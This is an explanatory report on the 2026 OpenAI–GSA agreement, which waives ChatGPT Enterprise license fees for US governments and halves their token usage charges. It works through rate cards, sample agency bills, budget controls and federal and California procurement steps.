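# The 2026 OpenAI–GSA Agreement: Free ChatGPT Licenses, Half-Price Usage and Cyber Defense Access for US Governments

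## The agreement and the $1 deal it replaced

The 2026 OpenAI–GSA agreement is a pricing arrangement between OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal agency that negotiates contracts other agencies can buy from. They announced it on September 10, 2026, and it runs from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. Participating federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no license fee for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, and pay half the standard price for what their staff use. The agreement replaced a 2025 offer that gave federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1.

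In September, GSA secured a price at which governments can buy ChatGPT services, but it did not buy any for the whole government. Each agency places and funds its own order, according to OpenAI's sign-up page for governments. Neither party announced a total value, and spending will depend on how many governments order and how heavily their staff use the product.

### Paying for users and paying for use

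Software companies usually charge organizations a fixed monthly license fee for each person with an account, regardless of how much that person uses the software. GSA calls this the platform-access fee. For ChatGPT Enterprise, it is normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

Under consumption-based pricing, the provider bills for the number of tokens that go into and come out of a language model. Tokens are pieces of text, often part of a word. A request to analyze a 300-page report uses far more tokens than a one-line question because the model has to process the report before it can answer.

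With a license fee, an agency knows its bill in advance but pays for idle accounts. Consumption-based pricing avoids that expense, but the agency cannot know its bill until staff have done the work. GSA's *Buy SI*, a web page for government buyers, warns that usage costs "can grow quickly" and advises agencies to set limits. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current label for AI.)

According to OpenAI's announcement, its standard terms include a license fee and a usage charge. The 2026 agreement removes the license fee and halves the usage charge. Under the $1 deal, the agency paid a flat sum regardless of how many people it signed up or how much they used ChatGPT.

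### OneGov

The agreement is part of OneGov, GSA's strategy of negotiating with technology makers as one buyer for the whole federal government. Before GSA launched OneGov on April 29, 2025, agencies had mostly bought software separately and through resellers. GSA's launch blog post, *Launching the OneGov Strategy, for IT* (2025), says this practice limited the agency's view of what the government was buying, complicated invoices and left gaps in accountability. Different agencies could also pay different prices for the same product. GSA decided to deal directly with manufacturers and obtain one set of prices and terms for all agencies, starting with software because licenses had become more complex and expensive.

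GSA already had two examples to build on, a governmentwide agreement with Microsoft and a temporary 71% cut in the price of Google Workspace, Google's package of office programs. Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) reported in May that GSA had no written strategy yet and was still working on one. At the start, OneGov was mainly a way of negotiating, so the deals themselves are a better guide to it than any founding text.

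Most OneGov deals run through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from which governments place orders. GSA negotiates each discount once and adds the offer to the catalog, and each agency decides whether to order. Many early deals were what GSA calls limited-time offers, which are large discounts with an end date. These were often sold through the same resellers whose role GSA meant to change, an arrangement GSA describes as a deliberate transition period.

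### The 2025 agreement

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all gained approval for the Multiple Award Schedule in early August 2025. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported that OpenAI's offer followed one day later. GSA announced on August 6, 2025, that every participating federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for one year for $1, with unlimited use of advanced models for a further 60 days. The offer also included training and a user community for federal employees. The previously contracted price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

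The terms were less generous than the announcement, though still very cheap. They appear on a page for buyers from a reseller, Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. The offer ran from August 14, 2025 to September 30, 2026, with the same end date for every customer, so an agency that joined at once had more than 13 months, while one that joined in April 2026 had less than six. The 60 days of "unlimited" use were the first 60 days of the subscription, and Carahsoft specified the amount as 100 million Advanced Model Units, the credits that paid for use of the more capable models. The 2025 agreement already included usage-based charges, because the $1 covered only what Carahsoft called "Core" ChatGPT Enterprise, and an agency that wanted more of the advanced models after the opening period could buy packs of credits as an add-on.

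The basic price was almost certainly $1 per agency, although GSA also published it as $1 per user. GSA's August 2025 release gave the per-agency price, but its list of current deals, *OneGov IT*, still gave $1 per user in May 2026. A department with 50,000 accounts would pay $1 at the first price and $50,000 at the second. OpenAI, which had to honor the offer, also gave the price as $1 per agency in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), and by late August 2026 GSA had changed its list to match. Press reports also gave $1 per agency, but they add little evidence because the reporters relied on the two announcements.

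The same list had shown an expiry date of August 13, 2026, one year after the offer opened. GSA also changed that date to September 30, which matches Carahsoft's page and is the last day of the federal fiscal year.

### From the trial price to the 2026 agreement

GSA officials had been preparing agencies for the end of the nominal prices. Earlier in 2026, Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said the agency was working to turn the short OneGov deals into longer-term programs, according to MeriTalk, another government technology publication. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not expect renewals at $1. He expected the companies to propose new prices based on how much agencies had used the service during the promotional period and what it cost to run.

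In August 2026 there was still no public plan for renewing the deals. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported that the offers for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would all expire at the end of September and that GSA had not answered repeated questions about renewal. OpenAI's spokesperson told FedScoop that the program had helped agencies "plan for continued use", but did not mention a price. On August 13 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, told an industry forum that some manufacturers had agreed to extend their offers, others were preparing new ones, and prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

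OpenAI's was a new offer. It came four weeks later, twenty days before the old one ran out. OpenAI also calls it OneGov 2.0.

| | 2025 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1 per agency; extra credits for advanced models sold separately | No license fee; 50% off the list price of tokens used |
| Buyers | Federal agencies | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Length | August 14, 2025 to September 30, 2026 | October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 |
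| Commitment | $1 for the whole period | No minimum order and no spending commitment |

The 2026 agreement makes ChatGPT cheaper for some government buyers and more expensive for others. The 50% discount applies to the standard commercial price, not to what federal agencies were paying in September 2026, which was close to nothing. An agency whose staff use ChatGPT every day will therefore pay more than before, unless it had been buying a lot of extra credits. States and counties could not use the 2025 agreement, so the new terms lower their price. California has since made its own statewide agreement with OpenAI on the same two terms, no platform fee and half-price usage, which OpenAI announced on December 4, 2026 in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*.

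Laura Stanton, acting commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, which runs governmentwide purchasing, explained the change in the agency's September release. She said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Now that they were working AI into their regular operations, she said, "providing consumption-based access is the next logical step."

This explanation is plausible, but it was given afterwards. In its August 2025 release, GSA presented the $1 offer as a way to speed up adoption of AI across the government, not as a trial, although a one-year limit and a nominal price do look like a trial. The September release also gives no figures on how much agencies had used ChatGPT. Its closest figure is the roughly 3.5 million federal employees for whom OneGov's AI agreements together had expanded access, some of whom may never have logged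 in. Stanton's reason also explains the end of a trial better than the switch to charging by the token, since GSA could have negotiated a discounted fee per user instead. Barbaccia's forecast partly explains that switch, because a company that has watched a year of usage and pays for the computing behind every answer has good reason to want a price that rises with use.

### What each party put in writing

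GSA and OpenAI announced the agreement separately on September 10. Their announcements differ in some details, but both include the central terms of half-price usage, no license fee, no minimum commitment, a 27-month term, and eligibility beyond the federal government. These terms are the best supported because both parties published them.

GSA wrote that it "expected" the offer to take effect on October 1, while OpenAI gave both the start and end dates without qualification. GSA had the offer live by November 25, 2026, when its *Buy SI* page listed a 50% discount on ChatGPT tokens until December 2028.

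Other details come only from OpenAI, including the normal license fee of $15, the estimate that the agreement extends eligibility across a public workforce of about 23 million people, and the promise of usage estimates and spending controls for buyers. The most important is the cyber defense offer, which gives verified governments half-price access to a service called Daybreak Blue. GSA's release does not mention Daybreak, and both *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) and MeriTalk attributed the Daybreak terms to OpenAI.

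The cyber offer could still be part of the agreement, since a press release is only a summary, but OpenAI's wording suggests that it is separate. OpenAI introduced the automatic approval of verified governments as part of "our new policy", and a company can usually change its own policy more easily than a term it has negotiated with GSA. Until GSA clarifies this, it is safer to treat the token discount as a term of the agreement and the Daybreak discount as a promise OpenAI made alongside it.

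A few terms appear only in GSA's material. GSA's release states that the agreement incorporates the agency's AI terms and conditions, which are meant to safeguard government data. Its OneGov page adds pricing protections, a requirement that OpenAI supply data on usage and savings, and a checkpoint after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a report on a website that covers AI. Bot Mutiny also points out that GSA promised 50% off without giving a price per token or identifying the list price being discounted, an omission that matters for budgeting.

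## What a government pays when the license is free

GSA announced half-price tokens but did not publish a price per token. OpenAI lists token prices on its rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise customers who pay by the token, and the prices below come from the November 20, 2026 version. These are general commercial rates, and OpenAI refers customers to their own agreements for the rates and discounts that apply to them. A government can still use the listed prices to estimate its bill.

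### From a request to a charge

When an employee sends ChatGPT a request, OpenAI counts the tokens the model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). It charges much less for input that the model has recently processed and can reuse, which it calls cached input. The charge at list price, the standard commercial price before any discount, is:

(input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

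Under the 2026 agreement, the government pays half of that.

Prices depend on the model. OpenAI offers some models only in Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks, and Codex, its coding agent. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps.

| Model | Available in | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra ("GPT-6 Pro" in chat) | Chat, Work, Codex | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
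| GPT-6.2 Astra | Work, Codex | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol ("GPT-6" in chat) | Chat, Work, Codex | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Work, Codex | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Work, Codex | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Suppose an analyst uploads a 300-page report and asks for a summary. Assuming roughly 200,000 tokens for the report and 2,000 for the summary, this costs 42 cents with GPT-6 Sol at list price and 21 cents under the agreement. With GPT-6 Astra, it costs $2.10 and $1.05. A follow-up question is cheaper because rereading the cached report with GPT-6 Sol costs 4 cents at list price instead of 40. A one-line question with a short answer costs a fraction of a cent.

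Users can also set how hard a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI charges the same price per token at every setting, but harder reasoning usually takes more tokens.

Agencies pay extra for some environments and features. Those that need an environment authorized under FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services as secure enough for government use, pay 1.1 times the standard rate before the discount. GSA's release extends the half-price discount to those environments, so these agencies should pay 55% of the ordinary list price. Fast mode, available in Work and Codex, doubles the price of a token, and the faster Ultrafast mode normally multiplies it by six. Each web search adds one cent plus the cost of the tokens in whatever the model finds, so a search can cost more than the short answer it helps to produce. Voice adds five cents a minute plus the cost of the model's tokens.

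### Half of a price that OpenAI sets

In its release, GSA promises "stable, discounted pricing" for more than two years, but the published terms fix only the 50% discount. OpenAI sets the standard price, so if it raised a model's price by 20%, a government paying half would also pay 20% more.

An agency's own order may offer more protection against price increases. OpenAI says in *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* that customers on token-based agreements pay their "contracted rates", which could mean rates fixed for the length of the contract. The pricing protections in GSA's listed terms may also limit increases. A buyer should find out which applies before using the November prices in a 2028 budget.

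OpenAI has already changed the rate card during the agreement. The October 31 version did not include GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks later, the card listed it at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for input and output and 60% less for cached input. OpenAI did not change the token prices of existing models.

Several prices are promotional, and OpenAI has already scheduled one increase. Ultrafast mode for the GPT-6.2 models costs three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times the standard rate from March 1. Agencies can avoid that increase by not using Ultrafast, but they have less control over the price of any model OpenAI releases in 2028.

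### The bill for a whole agency

A standard license costs $15 per user per month, or $180 a year. Let N be the number of users and U the value of everything they use in a year at list price. Then:

- Standard bill = 180N + U
- Bill under the agreement = 0.5U
- Total discount = (180N + 0.5U) ÷ (180N + U)

If an agency has 2,000 users who each use $24 worth of ChatGPT a month at list price, its usage over a year comes to U = $576,000. Each user's monthly $24 would pay for about 57 of the report summaries described above with GPT-6 Sol, or 11 with GPT-6 Astra. At standard prices, the agency would pay $360,000 for licenses plus $576,000 for usage, or $936,000 in total. Under the agreement it would pay $288,000, which is 69% less.

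If usage triples, the agreement bill triples to $864,000. The standard bill rises less than threefold, to $2,088,000, because the license fees stay the same, so the discount falls to 59%. The table extends the example to lighter and heavier use.

| Monthly use per person, at list price | Standard annual bill | Annual bill under the agreement | Total discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $480,000 | $60,000 | 88% |
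| $24 | $936,000 | $288,000 | 69% |
| $72 | $2,088,000 | $864,000 | 59% |
| $240 | $6,120,000 | $2,880,000 | 53% |

The free license matters most to an agency whose staff rarely use ChatGPT. An unused account costs nothing instead of $180 a year, so the agency can give one to everybody and see who finds a use for it. For heavy users, the license fee was a small part of the bill, so their total discount is close to 50%.

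These percentages probably overstate what a large agency saves, because large customers do not always pay list price. Under Anthropic's earlier pricing, for example, business customers typically received 10% to 15% off usage through its developer interface, according to *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, an August 2026 post by Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. A department with tens of thousands of staff might have negotiated a similar discount with OpenAI on its own.

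Under the 2025 agreement, a federal agency would have paid $1 for the 2,000 users in the example, plus any extra credits for advanced models. It would now pay $288,000, or $864,000 if they use ChatGPT three times as much.

Under the new terms, agencies also pay for routine use. On OpenAI's credit-based plans, customers did not need credits for the core models or for features such as search and file upload. The $1 deal, which also sold credits separately, probably worked the same way. On token-based plans, OpenAI charges even for "Instant" replies, the quick answers that involve little reasoning. An agency that never bought credits therefore used to pay nothing for extra messages and now pays for every message.

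The earlier contract price of $191 per user per year is probably a fairer comparison. At that price, the 2,000 users would have cost $382,000. The new terms cost less if the average employee uses less than about $32 a month at list price. The comparison is rough because the older contract covered different models and features.

### What counts as eligible usage

On its sign-up page, *A new offer for US government organizations*, OpenAI promises 50% off "eligible first-party usage" but doesn't define the phrase. First-party usually means the seller's own services. If that is the meaning here, the discount would exclude anything another company charges for, such as a paid database that an agency connects to ChatGPT. It could also exclude OpenAI models that an agency rents from a cloud provider under that provider's own contract. GSA lists cloud marketplaces among the ways to order, but an agency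 can buy ChatGPT through a marketplace without the cloud company running the model.

The word "eligible" also lets OpenAI exclude some of its own services. It already charges the standard price for Daybreak Red, its most restricted level of cyber access. It is less clear whether the discount covers web search and voice. In its release, GSA promises a discount on "token-based usage", while OpenAI charges for searches by the thousand and for voice by the minute. But in its own announcement, OpenAI offers half off "usage costs", which is broad enough to include both.

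The agreement almost certainly covers Codex, because the sign-up page names it and the Enterprise rate card includes its prices. The free license adds nothing for Codex-only accounts, however, because Enterprise customers could already add them without a fixed fee, as OpenAI announced in April in *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). For those accounts, the benefit of the agreement is the half-price usage.

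The published terms do not make clear whether the discount covers the application programming interface (API), which programmers use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models. An agency could use it to build, for example, a program that sorts incoming applications without anyone opening ChatGPT. The sign-up page mentions "OpenAI models", which could include the API, alongside ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. GSA's release mentions only "ChatGPT models", and OpenAI bills for the API separately from ChatGPT. The list price may be the same either way, since OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* also gives a price of $10 per million input tokens for that model through the API. An agency planning to build its own software should get the discount confirmed in writing, because that software could easily use more tokens than its staff do.

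Pricing for the same coding work in Codex depends on how the programmer connects. A programmer who signs in with a ChatGPT account pays the Enterprise rates. One who uses an API key, a code that identifies a developer account, pays API prices, which can include a surcharge for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. OpenAI waives that surcharge in Codex for people signed in through ChatGPT.

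### Why the bill is hard to predict

Usage from ordinary chat is fairly predictable, because a person can only type so many questions in a day. Usage from agents is much less predictable, because nobody knows in advance how many attempts a task will need. A coding agent reads files, makes a change, runs a test, reads the result and tries again, and at each step the model has to process much of the earlier work.

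An illustrative coding task might use 500,000 tokens of new input, 5 million of cached input and 100,000 of output. At list price, those tokens would cost $10 with GPT-6.2 Astra, or $20 in fast mode. They would cost $2.50 with GPT-6.2 Sol and 15 cents with GPT-6 Luna, although a weaker model might need more attempts or fail. A user's choice of model and speed can therefore change the price of a task more than a hundredfold, while the government's discount halves it.

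Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, estimated in March that agentic models need between 5 and 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. That range is a problem for a budget office because the high estimate is six times the low one. Gartner also did not expect AI companies to pass on all of the savings from their falling costs to business customers.

In August, Gartner forecast that the cost of running AI models for each agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, when the agreement ends, because falling model prices would encourage more complex work. If an agency's costs followed that forecast, a workflow at half price in 2028 would cost about two and a half times what it costs at full price now. Gartner was addressing companies that build AI products, so a government office that mostly drafts letters would probably see a smaller rise.

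In June, Gartner forecast that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The press release does not include the calculation, and Gartner sells advice on controlling such costs, so the date deserves some skepticism. Its explanation of why budgets fail is more useful. It says organizations let agents work without enough supervision, give models far more text than a task requires, and do not review which work used the most tokens. Gartner also found that many makers of coding agents do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens, and that customers often run out of money earlier than expected.

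Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, applied this finding to the government's new deals, writing that consumption-based pricing introduces a new cost problem rather than solving the old one. The warning is fair, but Gartner's June release covered only coding agents. OpenAI also answers part of the complaint by publishing its prices and formula, which lets an agency check the arithmetic on its invoice, though the agency still cannot know how many tokens a task will take until the task is finished.

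A few people can also account for much of the bill. Woo warned in the Forrester post that "a small group of power users" can turn successful adoption into a budgeting problem. The post was about Anthropic, but Woo saw OpenAI and other suppliers separating access fees from usage charges too.

Suppose 50 of the example agency's 2,000 users are programmers who each start running five of the $10 coding tasks every working day. At 20 working days a month, each programmer adds $1,000 a month at list price, and together they add $600,000 a year. That is more than the whole agency used before, and it raises the discounted annual bill from $288,000 to $588,000. An office that budgets by headcount would not anticipate the increase, because the number of accounts has not changed.

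### Estimates, limits and budgets

The agreement has no minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency pays less if its staff use ChatGPT less than expected. This spares governments a risk that companies face when they sign a contract based on a usage forecast. A forecast that is too high commits them to usage they do not need, which is why Forrester advises companies to question it before signing.

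An agency still needs a forecast for its own budget. OpenAI promises usage estimates, buyer guidance and advice on FinOps (tracking and controlling cloud spending). The estimates should help, but because OpenAI earns more when customers use more, the agency should compare them with its own records. GSA recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results, which would give the agency real token counts. The agency should include some programmers in that group and allow for growth, since Gartner expects light users to become regular ones as they get used to the tools.

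Administrators can cap the bill by setting a monthly dollar budget for the whole workspace, the shared ChatGPT environment that holds an organization's accounts, according to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Without that budget, the workspace's total spending has no cap, although limits on individual users can still apply. Administrators can also request alerts when spending reaches a chosen level, but the alerts don't stop further spending.

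When a federal agency that used credits under the $1 deal moves its workspace to dollars, its old limit on extra credits does not become a dollar budget. An administrator who set a limit in 2025 and assumes it still works may have no workspace cap. The budget also excludes API spending, which OpenAI manages separately, so an agency that builds its own software has to control that cost elsewhere.

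Limits on individual users deal with the problem of the 50 programmers. An administrator can set a default monthly limit for everyone, a different one for a group, and exceptions for particular people. If someone belongs to several groups, the highest group limit applies. Employees who run out can ask for more, and an administrator can approve an increase that lasts only until the end of the period. A task that starts below the limit can finish slightly above it, because OpenAI may not know the cost of a task until it ends.

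A strict budget can interrupt service partway through the month. Suppose the example agency caps its discounted spending at $24,000 a month to keep the year at $288,000. If usage triples, the money will run out around the 10th, and the features that OpenAI charges for may stop working until the budget resets or someone raises it. That would inconvenience an office that is only trying ChatGPT on the side, but one that relies on it for daily work would probably have to find more money.

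## Who can buy and how an order is placed

A government has no ChatGPT bill until it places an order. GSA leaves each government to decide whether it needs ChatGPT, follow its own purchasing rules, choose a seller and find the money.

GSA official Zach Whitman said the earlier OneGov deals had mainly been used to tell agencies, "Here are some options that we'd love for you to consider", according to Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). As OneGov neared its first anniversary, FedScoop reported that federal technology leaders praised the program but were confused about how it works.

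### Eligible governments and the 23 million workers

All three branches of the federal government can buy, so a federal court or a congressional office gets the same discount as a cabinet department. GSA's September release also lists state, local and tribal governments, and GSA's *Buy SI* page adds territorial governments. OpenAI's announcement does not mention territories, so a buyer in Guam or Puerto Rico should ask the seller to confirm in the quote that it is eligible.

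GSA's release includes state, local and tribal governments in the agreement itself, and Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees* reported the same from a document outlining the deal. OpenAI wrote that it was "also extending the same offer" to these governments, which could suggest a voluntary offer outside the agreement.

A federal agency may also authorize a contractor in writing to order through OneGov when this helps the contractor carry out a government contract, according to GSA's FAQ on the program. For example, a company that runs an agency's help desk might get the government price for that work. GSA wrote the FAQ before the 2026 agreement, so a contractor would need to check whether OpenAI's terms allow this.

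OpenAI says the agreement extends eligibility to about 23 million public workers. The company gives no source, but the number is close to the total on federal, state and local payrolls. That total includes police officers and bus drivers, and nearly half of it is staff at public schools and universities. Many of these employees do little work at a computer. It is unclear whether a school district can use this offer or has to buy ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's separate version for education.

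A city planner among the 23 million eligible employees can use ChatGPT under the agreement only after the city has ordered it and signed the planner up. OpenAI says more than one million government employees, or about 4% of the eligible workforce, already had access through its earlier agreements. It did not say how many of them use ChatGPT regularly.

### A federal order from start to finish

GSA advises agencies to start with the task they need help with and choose a product later. It also warns buyers that they may already have AI through their existing software or cloud services. For example, the 2,000-person agency from the earlier price examples might find that it needs a tool for summarizing case files, and that a program it already pays for can do the job.

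If the agency does need something new, it has to estimate how much its staff will use. Sellers can help with this, but the agency should check their arithmetic. WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, posted a seller's answers to a government buyer about ChatGPT Enterprise under the older credit system. The seller estimated that a typical policy analyst would use 3,500 to 5,000 Advanced Model Units a year, which it said was roughly 10 to 20 per working day. Over the 240 working days it assumed, the yearly figures come to about 15 to 21 a day. An agency that budgeted for 10 a day would have been short by nearly a third even if each analyst used only 3,500 a year.

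The agency's security staff also have to approve the service. GSA requires cloud providers to have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it. The agency then needs an authority to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a system. GSA recommends building on an authority granted by another agency to avoid repeating the work. It also tells buyers to involve data and privacy officials, who may limit what staff can put into ChatGPT.

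#### Quotes and competition

Orders from the Multiple Award Schedule fall under subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. In its answers to buyers, GSA states that OneGov agreements "are not exempt from these requirements". An agency must still obtain quotes, document that sellers had a fair opportunity and follow any approval rules of its own. GSA announced no exception for OpenAI in its September release.

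Under the long-standing version of FAR subpart 8.4, an agency can place a very small order with any seller on the schedule. For a medium-sized order it compares at least three sellers, and for a large one it has to invite enough sellers to expect three quotes. The government has been rewriting the FAR, so a contracting officer needs to check the current text and dollar thresholds.

Those thresholds are awkward to apply to a product with no license fee and no minimum order, because the agency has to forecast its usage to know how large the order is. The example agency expects to spend $288,000 a year but would spend $864,000 if usage tripled, and those two amounts could easily fall under different rules.

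The wording of the request also affects who can compete. If the agency asks for a tool that summarizes case files, sellers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all respond. Under subpart 8.4, an agency that asks for ChatGPT by name has traditionally had to justify limiting competition, except on the smallest orders. Only companies that sell ChatGPT can then compete. They can still offer different support, and GSA allows agencies to negotiate a lower price on an individual order.

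#### Choosing a seller

GSA says in its release that buyers can order directly, through a reseller or through a "supported" cloud marketplace. A reseller sells other companies' products, often with help setting them up. A cloud marketplace is an online store run by a cloud provider, where an agency may be able to add ChatGPT to a bill it already pays. GSA does not name the supported marketplaces in the release.

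Most agencies will probably start with a reseller. As of November 25, GSA's *Buy SI* page had the instruction "contact reseller" for ChatGPT, while GSA sent buyers of Perplexity, another AI product, to its own online store. According to GSA, resellers also handle payment terms and logistics and supply security-cleared staff, which a software maker may not be set up to do.

GSA says the baseline price is the same whichever route an agency takes, but the total can differ because resellers also sell add-ons. Under the 2025 agreement, for example, agencies could buy support packages of five weeks to a year, with help from the consulting firms Slalom and BCG, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI Government Solution Offer to US Federal Government Purchase Guide*. Buyers should ask for quotes that list token charges and services separately, since the 50% discount applies to usage and may not reduce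 consulting fees.

GSA keeps the fuller ordering details, including a sheet with the latest terms of each OneGov deal, on pages that only government users can open. Federal buyers can use the sheet to check a reseller's quote against the negotiated terms.

#### Funding the order

The agency pays from its own budget. A GSA office can help prepare and carry out purchases of common products, but the agency remains responsible for deciding what it needs.

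Consumption-based pricing complicates this step because the Antideficiency Act forbids federal agencies to commit money that Congress has not given them. An agency therefore has to put a maximum on the order and keep usage below it, rather than agree to pay for whatever its staff use. ChatGPT's spending controls help an agency stay within the law, so an administrator should set them before opening accounts to 2,000 people.

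The agreement runs for 27 months, covering two full federal fiscal years and the first quarter of a third, but Congress usually provides operating money one year at a time. An agency that wants ChatGPT for the whole term will probably have to fund it from three annual budgets. Since there is no spending commitment, the agency can stop when one year's money runs out.

### State, local and tribal purchases

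State, local, regional and tribal governments can buy from GSA's information technology schedule contracts through Cooperative Purchasing, a program Congress created in the E-Government Act of 2002. Eligible buyers include school districts and public universities, although OpenAI may still direct them to its education product.

The law lets each seller choose whether to offer its schedule prices to these governments. So a discount that GSA negotiates for federal agencies doesn't automatically reach a county, and the one in the 2025 agreement never did. OpenAI had to agree to sell to these governments before they could use the 2026 terms.

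Federal law lets a county buy through Cooperative Purchasing, but the county must still follow state law and its own policies. These might require competing quotes, a privacy review or a county board vote on spending above a certain amount. A tribal government likewise follows its own purchasing code. FAR subpart 8.4 governs federal buyers and does not replace any of these rules.

Some states base their own contracts on federal prices. In the California Multiple Award Schedules (CMAS) program, a supplier offers the state prices equal to or lower than those in an existing GSA contract. Buyers must still seek offers from at least three CMAS contractors. The Transbay Joint Powers Authority, a San Francisco transit agency, described the process in connection with a purchase of cybersecurity services.

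A government can also run its own procurement, as several did before the 2026 agreement. The Oregon Health Authority asked for 150 ChatGPT Enterprise licenses in a solicitation listed on BidNet Direct. At the normal fee of $15 a month each, those licenses would cost $27,000 a year before usage, a charge the new terms remove. Massachusetts agreed to a much larger contract with OpenAI for a ChatGPT-based assistant in a state government of nearly 40,000 workers, according to Mass Insider's *Massachusetts Launches Enterprise AI Assistant Across State Government* (2026). Governments that already have a contract need to find out whether they can switch to the new price before the contract ends.

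### How California buys ChatGPT

In mid-2025, California state bodies could get ChatGPT through the California Department of Technology's existing contracts, through its private cloud marketplace, or by signing with OpenAI or a reseller, according to the department's *Tech Alert* (2025). The department said it would offer simpler options in the future.

In December 2025, California invited AI companies to negotiate statewide contracts with discounts agreed in advance, according to BidPulsar's copy of the notice, *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025). Companies had until March 31, 2026 to respond. The contracts are part of the Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS) program. From June 29, state and local bodies could use them to buy low-risk office tools directly, according to the California Department of Technology's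 *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026).

The California Governor's Office (2026) announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. State departments could buy Claude at a 50% discount, and cities and counties could get the same price along with free training and technical help (California Department of Technology, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, 2026). Claude was the first AI assistant available statewide through the SITeS portal.

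OpenAI's agreement followed on December 4, a few weeks after California's attorney general sued the company. State and local agencies get the same price as under the GSA agreement, again with no minimum number of accounts or spending commitment. To order, agencies request a quote and submit the state's Form 20A, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026). OpenAI scheduled a webinar for buyers on December 10.

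A California agency that uses Form 20A is ordering under a state contract, although OpenAI presents the California deal as building on OneGov 2.0. The protections in GSA's agreement may not carry over, so the agency should check the state contract for the end date and any limits on price increases.

The state contract may also include access to OpenAI's API, which would let agencies build AI into their own software. GSA's published terms don't specify whether the federal agreement does. Faisal (2026) reported the API access in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants*, published on Paktechstan, a small technology news site. An agency planning such a project should check the contract before relying on the article.

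#### From Form 20A to an approved order

A state body sends its completed form through the technology department's online intake system, while a city or county emails it to the department's contract administrator. Before ordering, departments under the governor must also assess the risk of what they plan to do. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets out three levels:

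| Risk of the planned use | What a department under the governor must do |
|---|---|
| Low | Complete an assessment, keep it for auditors and go ahead with the order |
| Moderate | Submit the assessment and wait for the technology department's review, which may include a consultation |
| High | Submit the assessment, consult the technology department and wait for its recommendations |

The risk level depends on how staff will use the tool, so two offices buying the same ChatGPT accounts could face different amounts of work. A purchase for drafting and summarizing documents would probably count as low risk, and the office could order without waiting for a review. A purchase for helping decide who qualifies for a benefit would probably need the longer process. Moderate and high-risk purchases must also include special contract provisions on AI, according to the California Department of Technology's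 *Statewide Technology Procurement*.

Cities, counties and state bodies outside the governor's control do not have to follow the three levels, although the technology department encourages them to assess the risks themselves. A small town can therefore order with less state oversight than a large state department, though it is less likely to have AI specialists.

The state's general purchasing rules also apply. The California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange*, an online catalog of AI tools on statewide contracts, states that a listing is not approval to buy or use a product. The catalog has six suppliers of general office tools, so a department can compare ChatGPT with alternatives.

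Departments should also ask about administrative charges. The technology department charges 1.31% of the contract's value for many kinds of purchasing work on contracts below $100 million. It lists no separate rate for SITeS orders, but at 1.31% the charge on a $288,000 order would be about $3,800.

California's two agreements suggest that a state can sometimes match or beat the federal price by negotiating for itself. California got the same ChatGPT discount as GSA. It also got 50% off Claude, while *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) put Anthropic's discount for US governments generally at 40%. The Claude comparison is approximate because the two discounts may apply to different charges.

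### Orders since October 1

The number of governments that have ordered under the 2026 agreement is not public. GSA's November 25 page lists the offer but reports no orders, and OpenAI's figure of one million people with access predates the new terms. California has adopted the same terms since October 1, but its statewide agreement only makes the price available. Faisal reported that neither side had disclosed the agreement's total value or how many workers would use ChatGPT, and that each agency would decide whether to buy.

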